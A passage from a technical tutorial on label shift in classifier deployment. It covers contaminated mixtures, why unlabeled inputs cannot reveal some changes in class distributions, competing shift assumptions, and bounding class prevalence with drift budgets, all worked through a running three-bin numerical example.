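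With exact frequencies, the unexplained share of the pooled data is never larger than the size-weighted average of the groups' unexplained shares. It can be smaller, because an excess of middle scores at one site can cancel a shortage at another. Splitting the data can therefore reveal misfits that pooling hides, but it also produces apparent misfits that are only sampling noise. In groups of 50 cases from deployment A, the estimated unexplained share would average about 12 percent. The analyst should compare each group with synthetic samples of the same size from its fitted mixture and use a stricter threshold when there are many groups.

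With many features, inspecting every bin is impractical. *Entropic Projection Alignment* reweights source data to match selected averages in unlabeled deployment data, changing the source distribution as little as possible, and identifies the features responsible for a shift. To explain a violation of label shift, the analyst should apply it to source data already reweighted to the best-fitting class proportions.

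### When an unknown component is mixed in

Dussap and colleagues call one kind of violation *contaminated label shift*. The known classes keep their source distributions, but the deployment data also contain an unknown component r:

q(x) = Σ λ(y) p(x | y) + λ₀ r(x),

where λ₀ is the share of contamination and all the shares sum to one. The component may be a new class, corrupted records or anything else that the source data lack.

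The proof by Liu and colleagues rules out recovering these shares without a further assumption. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton show that recovery requires a region of inputs where the new class never appears and the known classes are linearly independent. Such a region does not always suffice. It is sufficient that the new class never overlaps with any known class, or that each known class has some inputs that occur in no other class, known or new. If the new class in B always scores in the middle, the low and high bins contain only known classes, and the linear program's solution gives the true shares. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that such conditions are not enough when the known classes also change.

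*Distribution feature matching*, the method of Dussap and colleagues, computes the average feature vector of each source class and of the deployment data, then finds the weighted average of the class vectors that is closest to the deployment vector. A "soft" version lets the weights sum to less than one and treats the remainder as contamination. Part of its error bound does not shrink with more data unless the contamination's average feature vector is orthogonal to those of the source classes. A Gaussian kernel, which gives distant points a similarity near zero, nearly meets this condition when the contamination lies far from every class. Inverting a confusion matrix lacks this protection because it uses as many features as classes, which leaves no direction orthogonal to all the class vectors.

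The middle-bin contamination in B does not meet the condition either. If the features are the three bins, soft matching attributes 9 percent of cases to contamination instead of 15.3 percent, because both source classes also have cases in the middle bin and it attributes some of the excess to them. If a faulty device put the contaminated cases in a fourth bin that contains no source cases, soft matching would recover their share exactly.

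Dussap and colleagues tested the method on five simulated normal classes with up to 30 percent contamination. Soft matching with a Gaussian kernel was clearly the best when the contamination was spread evenly over the data or far from the classes, but it was no longer robust when the contamination lay among the classes. They then removed one cell type at a time from the source side of the blood-cell data. The same method was again the most robust, and its advantage was greatest when the missing type was common.

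Lecestre (2026), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, proves a guarantee for maximum likelihood that holds wherever the contamination lies. The target is the class proportions among the uncontaminated cases. With k classes, n deployment cases and exact source distributions, the bound is

C × (total absolute error)² ≤ λ₀ + (k log(n/k) + ξ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ), where C depends on how well the classes are separated. Contamination does little harm to this bound if λ₀ is small compared with k log(n/k) / n. With two classes, that quantity is about 2.2 percent for 500 cases but only 0.04 percent for 50,000. More data therefore do not remove the error that contamination causes. The bound also limits the squared error, so 1 percent contamination can contribute an error proportional to 10 percent.

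Lecestre's result explains why Saerens and colleagues found EM more robust than the confusion-matrix method, but it doesn't provide usable error bars. With the constants in the proof, the bound for two classes needs more than 100 million cases to be informative.

Liu and colleagues instead assume that the logarithm of the ratio between any two class densities, including the new one, is a linear function of chosen features. Their model allows classes to overlap and gives confidence intervals for each class's share of the deployment data. They simulated three known classes and a new one that made up 40 percent of the deployment data. Their estimates had a relative bias of at most 1 percent, and the 95 percent intervals contained the true shares in 93 to 95 percent of runs. PULSE, Garg and colleagues' estimator for new classes, had biases of up to 12.5 percent.

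That simulation satisfied Liu and colleagues' model and violated the separation conditions that PULSE needs. Their test on real data is more informative. They used 2,000 mobile phones in four price ranges and left the most expensive range out of the source data:

| Price range | True share | Liu and colleagues | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.207 | 0.112 |
| Medium | 0.20 | 0.188 | 0.133 |
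| High | 0.20 | 0.191 | 0.368 |
| Very high (new class) | 0.40 | 0.414 | 0.388 |

PULSE was slightly more accurate for the new class but much worse for the others. This result comes from only one dataset, and price ranges are ordered, so extending the known classes in a straight line may suit them unusually well. The model wouldn't help with the running example because, with only three bins, any version flexible enough to fit both source classes could also fit any new class, and so could not determine the shares.

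### Options after a rejection

If inspection finds a broken sensor or pipeline, the team should repair it, rescore the affected cases and rerun the test. Otherwise, the right response depends on which assumptions are still credible.

A robust estimate is reasonable if the known classes are stable and the contamination is small. If B contains a new class that always scores in the middle, prevalence among the remaining cases is 0.26. Maximum likelihood gives 0.22 and flags give 0.20, and some users could tolerate those errors. But robustness to an extra component does not protect against changes in the known classes. If the positives changed instead, the true prevalence is 0.40 and all three figures are far too low.

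If another variable, such as age, explains the misfit, the team can adopt a weaker assumption. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk propose *conditional probability shift*, under which class proportions may change differently in each age group, but the other features keep the same distribution among people of the same class and age. Their method uses EM to estimate how class proportions depend on age, then rescales each person's class probabilities using the weights for their age. In their experiments, which included hospital records, it classified cases more accurately than label-shift methods, especially when overall prevalence had not changed. The new assumption implies a mixture condition within each age group, which the team should test on data it did not use to choose the assumption.

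When no exact assumption is credible, the team can report a range of class proportions by assuming a limit on how much the inputs within each class may have changed. Garg and colleagues define such a limit in *RLSbench*, but they warn that small limits are hard to verify with finite samples. A later section explains how to calculate these ranges.

The remaining option is to obtain labels. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026) studies a setting with a noisy score for every case in a contaminated pool and labels for a random subset. For B, even 20 labels from the middle bin would help distinguish the three explanations. About 7 percent of middle-scoring cases are positive if the negatives changed, and 60 percent are if the positives changed. If there is a new class, about half of the cases belong to neither known class, which the labels will show only if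 labelers can record "neither".

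## Changes that unlabeled data cannot expose

Deployment A passes every check described so far. Its estimated prevalence is between 0 and 1, the estimators agree, and a mixture of the source classes fits its scores exactly. Label shift would explain all this, but so would many changes that violate it. A short proof shows that collecting more unlabeled cases does not help distinguish these explanations.

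### Why no test on inputs can help

A test takes the labeled source data and n deployment inputs, and either rejects label shift or doesn't. It may also use random numbers, as a bootstrap does. If ψ is the probability that it rejects a given dataset, then

rejection rate = average of ψ(source data, x₁, …, xₙ),

where the source data come from P and the inputs from q(x). The deployment labels do not appear in this formula. If two joint distributions of inputs and labels, Q and Q′, have the same q(x), the test therefore rejects equally often under both.

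Now suppose Q violates label shift but its inputs still satisfy the mixture condition with some proportions π(y):

q(x) = Σ π(y) p(x | y).

Let Q′ be the distribution in which class y has probability π(y) and inputs from that class follow p(x | y). Label shift holds under Q′ by construction, and Q′ has the same input distribution as Q. A test with a false alarm rate of 5 percent rejects Q′ at most 5 percent of the time, and if it uses only unlabeled data, it rejects Q equally often. This is true at any sample size, whether the test uses predicted labels, scores, features or raw images.

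Estimators have the same problem. If the prevalence is 0.20 under Q′ and 0.40 under Q, any estimate's distances to these two values add up to at least 0.20. Every estimator therefore has an average error of at least 0.10 under at least one of Q and Q′.

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to prediction sets, lists of plausible labels that a classifier returns instead of a single guess. They require the list to include the true label at a stated rate, such as 90 percent, within every class. Their proof uses two deployment populations with the same inputs. In the first, a certain class occurs only among inputs that the classifier rates as typical of it, while in the second it also occurs among inputs rated as atypical. A rule that uses no deployment labels returns the same lists for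 both populations, even if it involves random choices. To cover the class in the second population, the rule must therefore return longer lists than necessary in the first.

Han and colleagues stress that their result applies when the shift is unrestricted. An assumption that links the deployment labels to the source data, such as label shift or covariate shift, may rule out one of the two populations without any deployment labels. More unlabeled inputs only make the estimate of q(x) more precise, and q(x) is the same in both populations.

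### When one class comes to look like another

Suppose a share a of the positives comes to look exactly like source negatives, while the other positives and all negatives stay as they were. With a true prevalence of q, the deployment inputs follow

q [(1 − a) p(x | positive) + a p(x | negative)] + (1 − q) p(x | negative)

= q(1 − a) p(x | positive) + [1 − q(1 − a)] p(x | negative).

This is a mixture of the source classes, and every consistent estimator converges to a prevalence of q(1 − a) instead of q.

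Deployment A could have arisen this way, with a true prevalence of 0.40 and half the positives looking like negatives. The positives would then score low, middle and high with frequencies of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45, and sensitivity would have fallen from 0.80 to 0.45. Adding 60 percent of the negative row to 40 percent of the new positive row gives 0.58, 0.18 and 0.24, which are A's frequencies. The estimates from all three bins and from maximum likelihood are all 0.20, which would be wrong. A finer summary would not help, because the changed positives look like negatives in every respect.

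The consequences for 1,000 cases are large:

| Among 1,000 cases from deployment A | If label shift holds | If half the positives look like negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 200 | 400 |
| Positives that the classifier flags | 160 | 180 |
| Positives that it misses | 40 | 220 |
| Negatives that it flags | 80 | 60 |

A team that reviewed only the flagged cases would be reassured, because 75 percent of them would be positive instead of the expected 67 percent. The error rate would rise among the unflagged cases, where 29 percent would be positive instead of 5 percent.

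The COVID example from the first section works the same way. Judged by loss of smell alone, about 68 percent of the infected people who would once have stood out came to look uninfected, so the estimate q(1 − a) is 3.2 percent when the true value is 10 percent. Other symptoms might have exposed the change.

Negatives can also come to look like positives. If a share b of them does, the estimate converges to

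q(1 − a) + (1 − q) b.

The two changes can cancel out. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.20, half the positives look like negatives, and one in eight negatives looks like a positive. The estimate is then correct at 0.20, and the scores again match deployment A. But only 37.5 percent of flagged cases are positive, compared with the 67 percent expected under label shift, so even a correct prevalence estimate is weak evidence that the classifier still works.

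In an example from Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, everyone looks like a source positive. This is the extreme case where a = 0 and b = 1, and the estimated prevalence is 1 whatever the true prevalence is. Vaz and colleagues use the example to explain why their test loses power at γ = 2 in the Gaussian scenario, where a mixture with a prevalence of 1 fits perfectly although the true prevalence is 0.60. The same happens at γ = 5 in their exponential scenario.

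Even a large change can therefore be undetectable, depending on how the cases move. In the Gaussian scenario, suppose half the negatives take on the positives' distribution and the rest do not move. The estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.80, and no test can detect the change. If all the negatives instead move halfway, as they do at γ = 1, the fit is no longer exact, and a test will detect the change if the sample is large enough.

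A change that makes some positives score approximately like the old negatives is nearly as hard to detect as one that makes them match exactly. Suppose the changed half of the positives in deployment A scores low 68 percent of the time, middle 22 percent and high 10 percent, instead of the negatives' 70, 20 and 10 percent. The middle bin then holds 18.4 percent of deployment cases instead of 18 percent, and the true prevalence is still twice the estimate. If the source frequencies were known exactly, a test would need about 68,000 deployment cases to detect the change 80 percent of the time. If they were estimated from 500 held-out cases per class, the test would detect it only about 6 percent of the time, even with unlimited deployment data.

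### Every set of proportions fits

If the class-conditional distributions can change without limit, the inputs give no information about the class proportions. Every class could have the deployment input distribution itself, so that q(x | y) = q(x) for every y. Any weighted average of identical distributions is that same distribution, so any class proportions would fit the inputs. Deployment A could have a prevalence of 0.90 if positives and negatives both now score low 58 percent of the time, middle 18 percent and high 24 percent. The score's histogram would not change, even though the score would no longer distinguish positives from negatives.

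The two classes could also have swapped input distributions. Suppose 80 percent of deployment cases are positive, positives look like source negatives, and negatives look like source positives. The scores would then match deployment A exactly, but the classifier would be right in only 12 percent of cases, rather than the 88 percent expected under label shift. At a prevalence of 0.50, a swap would leave the overall input distribution the same as in the source, so a monitoring team would see no change.

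*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) describes the general problem that, even when an analyst can recover the components of a mixture, the data don't determine which component belongs to which label. Matching them requires a separate assumption, which label shift supplies by requiring each class to keep its old distribution. A complete swap of sick and healthy patients is hard to imagine, but a partial swap is easier to imagine when there are many classes. For example, two groups of fraudsters could adopt each other's methods.

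When many answers fit the data, software can still return a single one, commonly by adding a penalty that favors small changes. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, points out that a penalty can select a solution without supplying the missing information. For deployment A, a penalty on changes within classes would select label shift, because label shift involves no such changes. Label shift may be a sensible default, but the penalty's selecting it isn't evidence that the classes stayed the same.

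### Covariate shift fits deployment A equally well

The alternatives so far involve classes that change in particular ways. Deployment A also has a more ordinary explanation. Under covariate shift, each score bin keeps its source share of positives. The prevalence is the average of these shares, weighted by the deployment frequencies:

0.58 × 0.125 + 0.18 × 0.333 + 0.24 × 0.889 = 0.346.

Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, derives this estimator from the law of total probability. The first round of EM averages the unadjusted source probabilities, so it also gives the covariate-shift estimate of 0.346. Continuing EM until the proportions settle gives the label-shift estimate of 0.20.

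To check the covariate-shift estimate, Tasche suggests weighting each source case by the ratio of deployment to source frequency for its input, then taking the weighted share of positives. For deployment A this also gives 0.346, so the covariate-shift estimators agree with each other, just as the label-shift estimators agree on 0.20. The check can reveal errors in the estimated ratios or probabilities, but with exact figures the two covariate-shift estimates are always equal. For deployment B, both would be 0.371.

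Tasche writes that data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. This is true of deployment A, but the inputs of deployment B are enough to rule out label shift. Unlabeled data cannot rule out covariate shift, because covariate shift can produce any input distribution, provided that every kind of input in deployment also occurs in the source. A team that switches to assuming covariate shift after a test rejects label shift therefore can't test its new assumption without labels.

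### Accuracy without labels

The same inputs are compatible with very different error rates:

| Explanation of deployment A | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 12% |
| Covariate shift | 0.346 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 16% |
| Half the positives look like negatives | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 28% |
| Classes swapped | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 88% |

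Suppose an analyst knows the source distribution and the distribution of deployment inputs exactly. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that the analyst can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the deployment data only if this knowledge, together with the assumptions about the shift, determines the probability of each class given a deployment input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the deployment data.

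Given any two versions of q(y | x) that both fit, their proof constructs a classifier that makes more errors under the first than under the second. The classifier predicts negative wherever the first version gives positives a higher probability than the second does, and positive wherever the first gives them a lower one. For deployment A, covariate shift gives positives a higher probability than label shift does in every bin, so the classifier predicts negative for everyone. Its error rate is 34.6 percent under covariate shift and 20 percent under label shift.

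No method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two normally distributed classes, comparing a classifier's error under covariate shift with its error under label shift. They state that the two errors differ for every classifier, but their derivation appears to contain a sign error. The difference has two terms with opposite signs, which cancel for some classifiers. In the running example, a classifier that flags all high scores and a random half of the middle scores has an error rate of about 19 percent under both assumptions. The impossibility result still holds because it requires only one classifier whose errors differ.

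The same paper proposes a practical method called average thresholded confidence. The analyst chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the source error rate. The share of deployment cases below that threshold is then the estimated deployment error rate. On a range of image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

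In the running example, the classifier gets 15 percent of source cases wrong, and 15 percent of source cases fall in the middle bin, where confidence is lowest. The method therefore estimates the deployment error rate as the share of deployment cases in that bin, which is 18 percent for deployment A. This estimate is the same under every explanation in the table, although the actual error rate ranges from 12 to 88 percent. The benchmark results are evidence that the method suits the shifts in those benchmarks. Whether it suits a new deployment depends on how the data changed, which the unlabeled inputs do not reveal.

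### Factorizable joint shift

In 2021, He and colleagues proposed an assumption that seemed to avoid the choice between label shift and covariate shift. Under *factorizable joint shift*, the change in frequency of each combination of input and class is the product of two factors, one for the input and one for the class:

q(x, y) / p(x, y) = u(x) v(y).

Label shift is the special case where u(x) is constant, and covariate shift is the case where v(y) is constant. Tasche's 2026 paper shows that every change of this type amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the reverse.

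With two classes, factorizable joint shift is too general for unlabeled data alone to determine the class prevalence. Tasche (2022) proves in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* that any deployment input distribution is compatible with every prevalence strictly between 0 and 1, each produced by exactly one factorizable joint shift. The proof requires that the inputs carry some information about the class but never determine it with certainty.

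In the running example, the assumption means that the odds of being positive change by the same factor c in every bin. As c varies, the prevalence of deployment A takes every value between 0 and 1:

| Factor c | Prevalence | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (label shift) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| 1.49 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.33 |

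All these rows reproduce A's score frequencies exactly. An algorithm by He and colleagues was designed to estimate the two factors without deployment labels, but they reported that it tended to return covariate shift. Tasche suspects that the algorithm's objective implicitly assumes covariate shift. An analyst who saw only the output might mistake this tendency for evidence of covariate shift in the data.

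Tasche suggests two ways to get a unique answer. An analyst who knows the class proportions from another source can solve for the remaining constants. Otherwise, the analyst can fix those constants in advance. Setting them all to 1 gives the maximum-likelihood equations for label shift, so the answer for deployment A is 0.20 again.

An analyst who knows the prevalence can determine the error rate only by also assuming factorizable joint shift. If the prevalence is 0.40, that assumption implies a sensitivity of 0.55. But if half the positives look like negatives, the prevalence is also 0.40 and the sensitivity is 0.45. That change is not factorizable, because it multiplies the odds by a different factor in each bin (2.67 in the low bin, 1 in the middle and 0.375 in the high).

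Factorizable joint shift also rules out some hidden changes by definition. Tasche shows that with two classes, if the input distribution and the prevalence are both unchanged, the assumption implies that nothing has changed. It therefore excludes a swap of two equally common classes, the change a monitoring team would be least likely to notice.

For more than two classes, Tasche leaves open when the equations have a solution and when it is unique. But label shift and covariate shift still both fit the inputs whenever the mixture condition holds, and they usually give different class proportions.

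### General conditional shift

Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, propose a stricter assumption that does give a unique answer. Under *general conditional shift*, the distribution of inputs changes by the same factor h(x) in every class:

q(x | y) = h(x) p(x | y) for every class y.

Each class-conditional distribution must still sum to 1, so h(x) must average 1 within every source class. Lang and Liu also assume that the source classes are linearly independent and that every class occurs in deployment. They prove that the inputs then determine both the class proportions and h(x). In Tasche's terms, this is factorizable joint shift with all constants set to 1.

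A change in equipment could satisfy general conditional shift. Suppose a hospital moves half its patients to another scanner that was already in use, and its choice of scanner never depends on the diagnosis. That scanner's share of the images then grows by the same factor among positives and negatives. If each scanner's images of each class look the same as before, the assumption holds even though label shift fails.

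The reason for the unique answer is the link to maximum likelihood. Write m(x) for the mixture Σ q(y) p(x | y), so that h(x) = q(x) / m(x). The requirement that h(x) average 1 within each class becomes

Σ q(x) p(x | y) / m(x) = 1 for every class y,

where the sum runs over the inputs. These are the equations that the maximum-likelihood proportions satisfy when they are all positive, and with linearly independent classes only one set of proportions satisfies them. Lang and Liu accordingly estimate the proportions by maximum likelihood, using a neural network's class probabilities. They never have to estimate h(x), because it cancels when they compute the probability of each class for a new case.

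The same equations show why assuming general conditional shift can't expose hidden changes. When the mixture condition holds, as it does in deployment A, h(x) = 1 is a solution and therefore the only one. An analyst who makes this assumption must conclude that label shift holds and that the prevalence is 0.20. That conclusion is wrong if half the positives actually look like negatives, because a change in the positives alone violates the assumption.

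Deployment B fails every test of label shift on its three bins but fits general conditional shift exactly. Under that model, the prevalence is 0.22, and in both classes low scores are 0.81 times as frequent as before, middle scores 1.69 times and high scores 0.94 times. Unless the analyst restricts h(x) further, the model fits any input distribution for which maximum likelihood gives every class a positive share. General conditional shift therefore provides a prevalence estimate for B but almost no way to check it from inputs.

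Lang and Liu motivate their assumption with the change in patients' symptoms after the arrival of COVID-19. But a new variant changes the symptoms of infected people without affecting everyone else, so no common factor h(x) describes the change in both groups. If loss of smell is the only recorded symptom, the two averages of h(x) can both equal 1 only if h(x) = 1 for every x, so the assumption allows no change in symptoms.

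Choi used a flexible model of the shift to estimate changes in inputs and labels together, then used the estimate to adjust the prediction sets of a classifier or regression model. One method only reweighted the source cases that set the size of the prediction sets, while another also adjusted the predicted probabilities. In a simulation where the model of the shift was correct and the inputs were informative, adjusting the probabilities too made the sets about 30 percent shorter, with coverage close to the target. In other simulations this extra adjustment caused large losses of coverage, and on real data it gave no consistent benefit. Choi describes it as an open problem to decide when to use the adjustment with only source labels and deployment inputs.

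### What outside knowledge can exclude

Only information from outside the unlabeled inputs can rule out a hidden change. Such information varies in how many hidden changes it rules out and how much an analyst can trust it.

**Causal direction.** When a disease causes its symptoms, the causal argument for label shift favors the estimate of 0.20 for deployment A over 0.346. If the features cause the class instead, Tasche recommends assuming covariate shift. But causal direction only gives a reason to prefer one assumption over the other, and both may be false. Knowing that the class causes the features does not rule out a change in how it produces them. Infection caused the symptoms of both delta and omicron, yet the symptoms changed.

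**Known class proportions.** Tasche mentions central banks, the International Monetary Fund and national statistical offices as possible sources of class proportions. A reliable survey that found a prevalence near 0.40 in the population behind deployment A would refute label shift without any deployment labels. A survey result of 0.20 would be less conclusive, because changes in the positives and negatives can cancel out. The survey also has to cover the same population and period as the deployment data and define a positive in the same way. For example, a national infection rate may be far from the rate among people who come to a hospital with a cough.

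**Records of the measurement process.** If a hospital has used the same scanners, software and protocols since it collected the source data, an analyst can largely rule out changes in equipment. Complete logs are good evidence that these stayed the same, but they don't record changes in the patients or the disease.

Fraudsters try to make their transactions look legitimate, and spammers try to make their messages look like ordinary mail. Because both are trying to make positives look like negatives, a good fit deserves less trust in fraud and spam detection than in the diagnosis of a slowly changing disease. A falling fraud estimate may mean that fraud has become rarer or that fraudsters have become better at hiding it.

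**Comparisons between groups.** Suppose deployment A combines equal numbers of cases from two hospitals:

| Population | Low | Middle | High | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Second hospital | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Both (deployment A) | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The data from each hospital fit a mixture of the source classes exactly, so tests on the separate hospitals pass too. But if the two hospitals serve similar patients, prevalence estimates of 0.40 at the first and zero at the second are hard to believe. A likely explanation is that positives at the second hospital have come to look like negatives. This evidence depends on knowing that the patients are similar, as well as on the estimates. If the change had affected both hospitals equally, both estimates would be a plausible 0.20, and comparing them would not reveal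 the change.

Tasche proposes a related check for label shift. The analyst estimates prevalence in each group with that group's own confusion matrix, combines the estimates, and compares the result with the pooled estimate. The two must agree under label shift. In this example they also agree, at 0.20, if the classifier had the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals in the source data. The team therefore has to look at each hospital's estimate as well as the combined one.

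Knowing which variables drive a shift can justify a weaker assumption than label shift. *Sparse joint shift*, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, requires the class-conditional distributions to be stable only within groups, such as patients of the same age and gender. An important case is the conditional probability shift of Teisseyre and Mielniczuk. According to Tasche, the inputs usually determine the class proportions under sparse joint shift if a reasonably accurate classifier is available. But the analyst has to know the right groups, and Tasche says that how to find them without theoretical guidance is an open problem. Unlabeled data still cannot reveal positives that come to look like negatives within an age group.

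If a hospital has measured sensitivity on labeled data every year for a decade and it has always been between 0.75 and 0.85, a sudden fall to 0.45 is unlikely, though a new variant or a new kind of fraud may have no precedent. Such a record rarely justifies claiming that the classes have not changed at all, but it can justify a limit on how much they have changed, which is enough to narrow the range of possible prevalences.

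## Bounding class proportions when the classes themselves may have changed

A *drift budget* is a stated limit on how far each class-conditional distribution may have moved since developers collected the source data. Instead of a single estimate, the analyst reports every prevalence consistent with both the observed inputs and the budget. Econometricians call this *partial identification* and the resulting range the *identified set*. Unlike a confidence interval, the set does not shrink to a point as the sample grows, because its width comes from the drift the budget allows. A budget of zero means assuming label shift, while an unlimited budget allows every prevalence.

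### Two classes and one flag rate

Let r be the flag rate in deployment, s the sensitivity there, and f the false-positive rate, meaning the share of negatives that the classifier flags. Since r = qs + (1 − q)f, the prevalence is

q = (r − f) / (s − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula with f in place of one minus the specificity. But s and f now refer to the deployment population, where nobody has measured them. Suppose the analyst is confident only that s lies between 0.70 and 0.90 and f between 0.05 and 0.15. The flag rate is 0.24, as in both deployments of the running example.

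As long as r lies between f and s, the prevalence falls when either rate rises. If the classifier catches more of the positives, fewer positives are enough to produce the observed flags. If it flags more of the negatives, fewer flags are left for positives to explain. The lowest prevalence therefore combines the highest s with the highest f, and the highest prevalence combines the lowest s with the lowest f:

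lowest: (0.24 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.12

highest: (0.24 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.29

Comparing a "worst" classifier (low sensitivity, many false positives) with a "best" one instead gives an interval from 0.16 to 0.22, about a third of the correct width.

When positives are rare, the estimate is more sensitive to f than to s, so an analyst gains most by learning more about the negatives. Near the original values, a change of one percentage point in s moves the estimate by q / (s − f), or 0.29 points, while the same change in f moves it by (1 − q) / (s − f), or 1.14 points. If f were known to be 0.10, the range for s would leave a prevalence of 0.175 to 0.233. If s were known to be 0.80, the range for f, though narrower, would leave a prevalence of 0.138 to 0.253.

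*Partial identification of probability distributions with misclassified data* (Molinari, 2008) treats the same problem with any number of categories. The observed frequencies equal a matrix of misclassification probabilities times the true frequencies, and the analyst states whatever is known about the matrix as restrictions on its entries. Label shift is the extreme case in which every entry is restricted to its source value. Given the restrictions, the method finds the identified set for any numerical feature of the true distribution. Molinari applied it to types of pension plan in the American Health and Retirement Study.

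### A linear program for many classes and bins

With several classes and bins, checking corners by hand becomes impractical. The equations also contain products of two unknowns, the proportion of a class and its share in a bin. The analyst can avoid these products by working with the joint mass m(y, j), the fraction of all deployment cases that belong to class y and fall in bin j. The proportion of a class is then a sum,

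q(y) = Σ m(y, j) over the bins j,

and a budget of δ for each bin probability gives only linear constraints:

Σ m(y, j) over the classes y = q(g = j) for every bin j

[p(g = j | y) − δ] q(y) ≤ m(y, j) ≤ [p(g = j | y) + δ] q(y) for every class y and bin j

m(y, j) ≥ 0.

Minimizing and maximizing q(y) for the class of interest gives the two ends of its range. Every value between them also fits, because any weighted average of two solutions is a solution.

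For deployment A with a budget of 0.05, the prevalence can be anywhere from 0.129 to 0.271. Flags alone give the same range, since s may lie between 0.75 and 0.85 and f between 0.05 and 0.15. The middle bin does not narrow it because the bin's source frequencies, 0.20 and 0.10, are so close that, with a drift of 0.05, the bin alone allows any prevalence from 0 to 0.70. The low bin alone allows 0.117 to 0.283.

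The check is simpler when every class has the same budget δ and no bin would need a negative share. A prevalence then fits the data if and only if the source mixture with that prevalence is within δ of the observed frequency in every bin. This is because moving both classes by the same amount moves their mixture by that amount, and no other combination within the budget can move it further. For small budgets, the range for deployment A is therefore 0.20 ± δ / 0.70, where 0.70 is the gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate.

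| Drift budget per bin | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | No prevalence fits |
| 0.02 | 0.171 to 0.229 | No prevalence fits |
| 0.05 | 0.129 to 0.271 | No prevalence fits |
| 0.10 | 0.057 to 0.343 | No prevalence fits |
| 0.15 | 0 to 0.369 | 0.164 to 0.369 |

The set for deployment B is empty until the budget reaches 0.12 (0.1206 to be exact, since the positives' low bin cannot fall below zero). A goodness-of-fit test of label shift checks whether the set is empty at a budget of zero, after allowing for sampling error. The smallest budget that fits measures how badly the assumption fails, but it is only a lower limit on the real drift. Deployment A, for example, fits with no drift, but the hidden prevalence of 0.40 from the previous section would require sensitivity to have fallen by 0.35.

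If the set is empty, an analyst should not raise the budget until some prevalence fits and then report the result. For deployment B, a budget of 0.1206 allows only one prevalence, about 0.21. This looks very precise only because 0.1206 is the smallest budget that allows any prevalence at all. At a budget of 0.15, the range is already 20 points wide.

The analyst can bound other quantities by changing what the same program maximizes. With a budget of 0.05 in deployment A, between 46 and 85 percent of flagged cases are positive, compared with 67 percent under label shift. The classifier misses between 19 and 68 positives per 1,000 cases instead of 40, and its error rate is between 7 and 17 percent instead of 12. With several classes, the analyst should bound a quantity such as total cost directly, because the classes usually cannot all reach the top of their ranges at once.

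### Drift relative to the distance between classes

The formula 0.20 ± δ / 0.70 is a case of a result in Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Test*. They want to know whether a system such as a power grid will become unstable under more than a tolerated share of operating conditions, without simulating every new condition. Their method learns a summary of the conditions and assumes that its distribution within the stable and unstable classes has not changed. They prove that if those distributions do drift, the apparent share of unstable cases moves by at most

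drift / distance between the two classes,

where drift is an average over the classes, weighted by their deployment proportions. A classifier that separates the classes well therefore tolerates more drift. The team can also keep the test valid in large samples by adding the drift budget to its rejection threshold.

Their simulations also let them measure the drift, because they knew the true labels. In a model of a mass on a spring, shifts that left the risk unchanged produced an average drift below 4 percent of the distance between the classes. When they changed the force on the mass so that the risk increased, the unstable class drifted by 45 to 100 percent of that distance, and the test raised alarms earlier than the true share of unstable cases justified. A drift budget based only on the shifts that left the risk unchanged would have been far too small to cover this change.

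Azizzadenesheli and colleagues use a similar measure in their error bound, the average of |1 − p(x | y) / q(x | y)| over deployment cases. Averages of this kind can stay small even when a rare class changes completely. A class that makes up 1 percent of deployment cases, for example, adds at most 0.02 to the measure. An analyst who cares about a rare class therefore needs a separate limit on how much that class may have changed.

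The limit also has to suit the number of bins. With 20 bins that each hold about 5 percent of a class, a limit of 0.05 on the change in each bin would let any bin empty or double. A limit on the total share of each class that may change bins is then more useful, and it can also be expressed in a linear program.

### One stable class and one free class

Sometimes the analyst trusts one class completely and the other not at all. During an outbreak of a new variant, uninfected people may look as they always did while the symptoms of infected people change in unknown ways. The deployment distribution is then

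q(x) = (1 − q) p(x | negative) + q u(x),

where u(x) is the unknown distribution of the positives. The only constraint is that negatives cannot account for more cases in a bin than the bin contains. In deployment A, the low bin requires 0.70 (1 − q) ≤ 0.58, so at most 82.9 percent of cases are negative. The other bins require less. There is no upper limit on prevalence, because the positives could have the whole deployment distribution to themselves. The identified set is therefore 0.171 to 1.

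Machine-learning researchers call this problem *mixture proportion estimation*. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) calls the largest possible weight of the known component its *maximal proportion*. This proportion equals the smallest ratio of the mixture's density to the component's density, here 0.58 / 0.70 = 0.829. Any smaller weight also fits the mixture, since the analyst can reassign some of the known component's cases to the unknown one.

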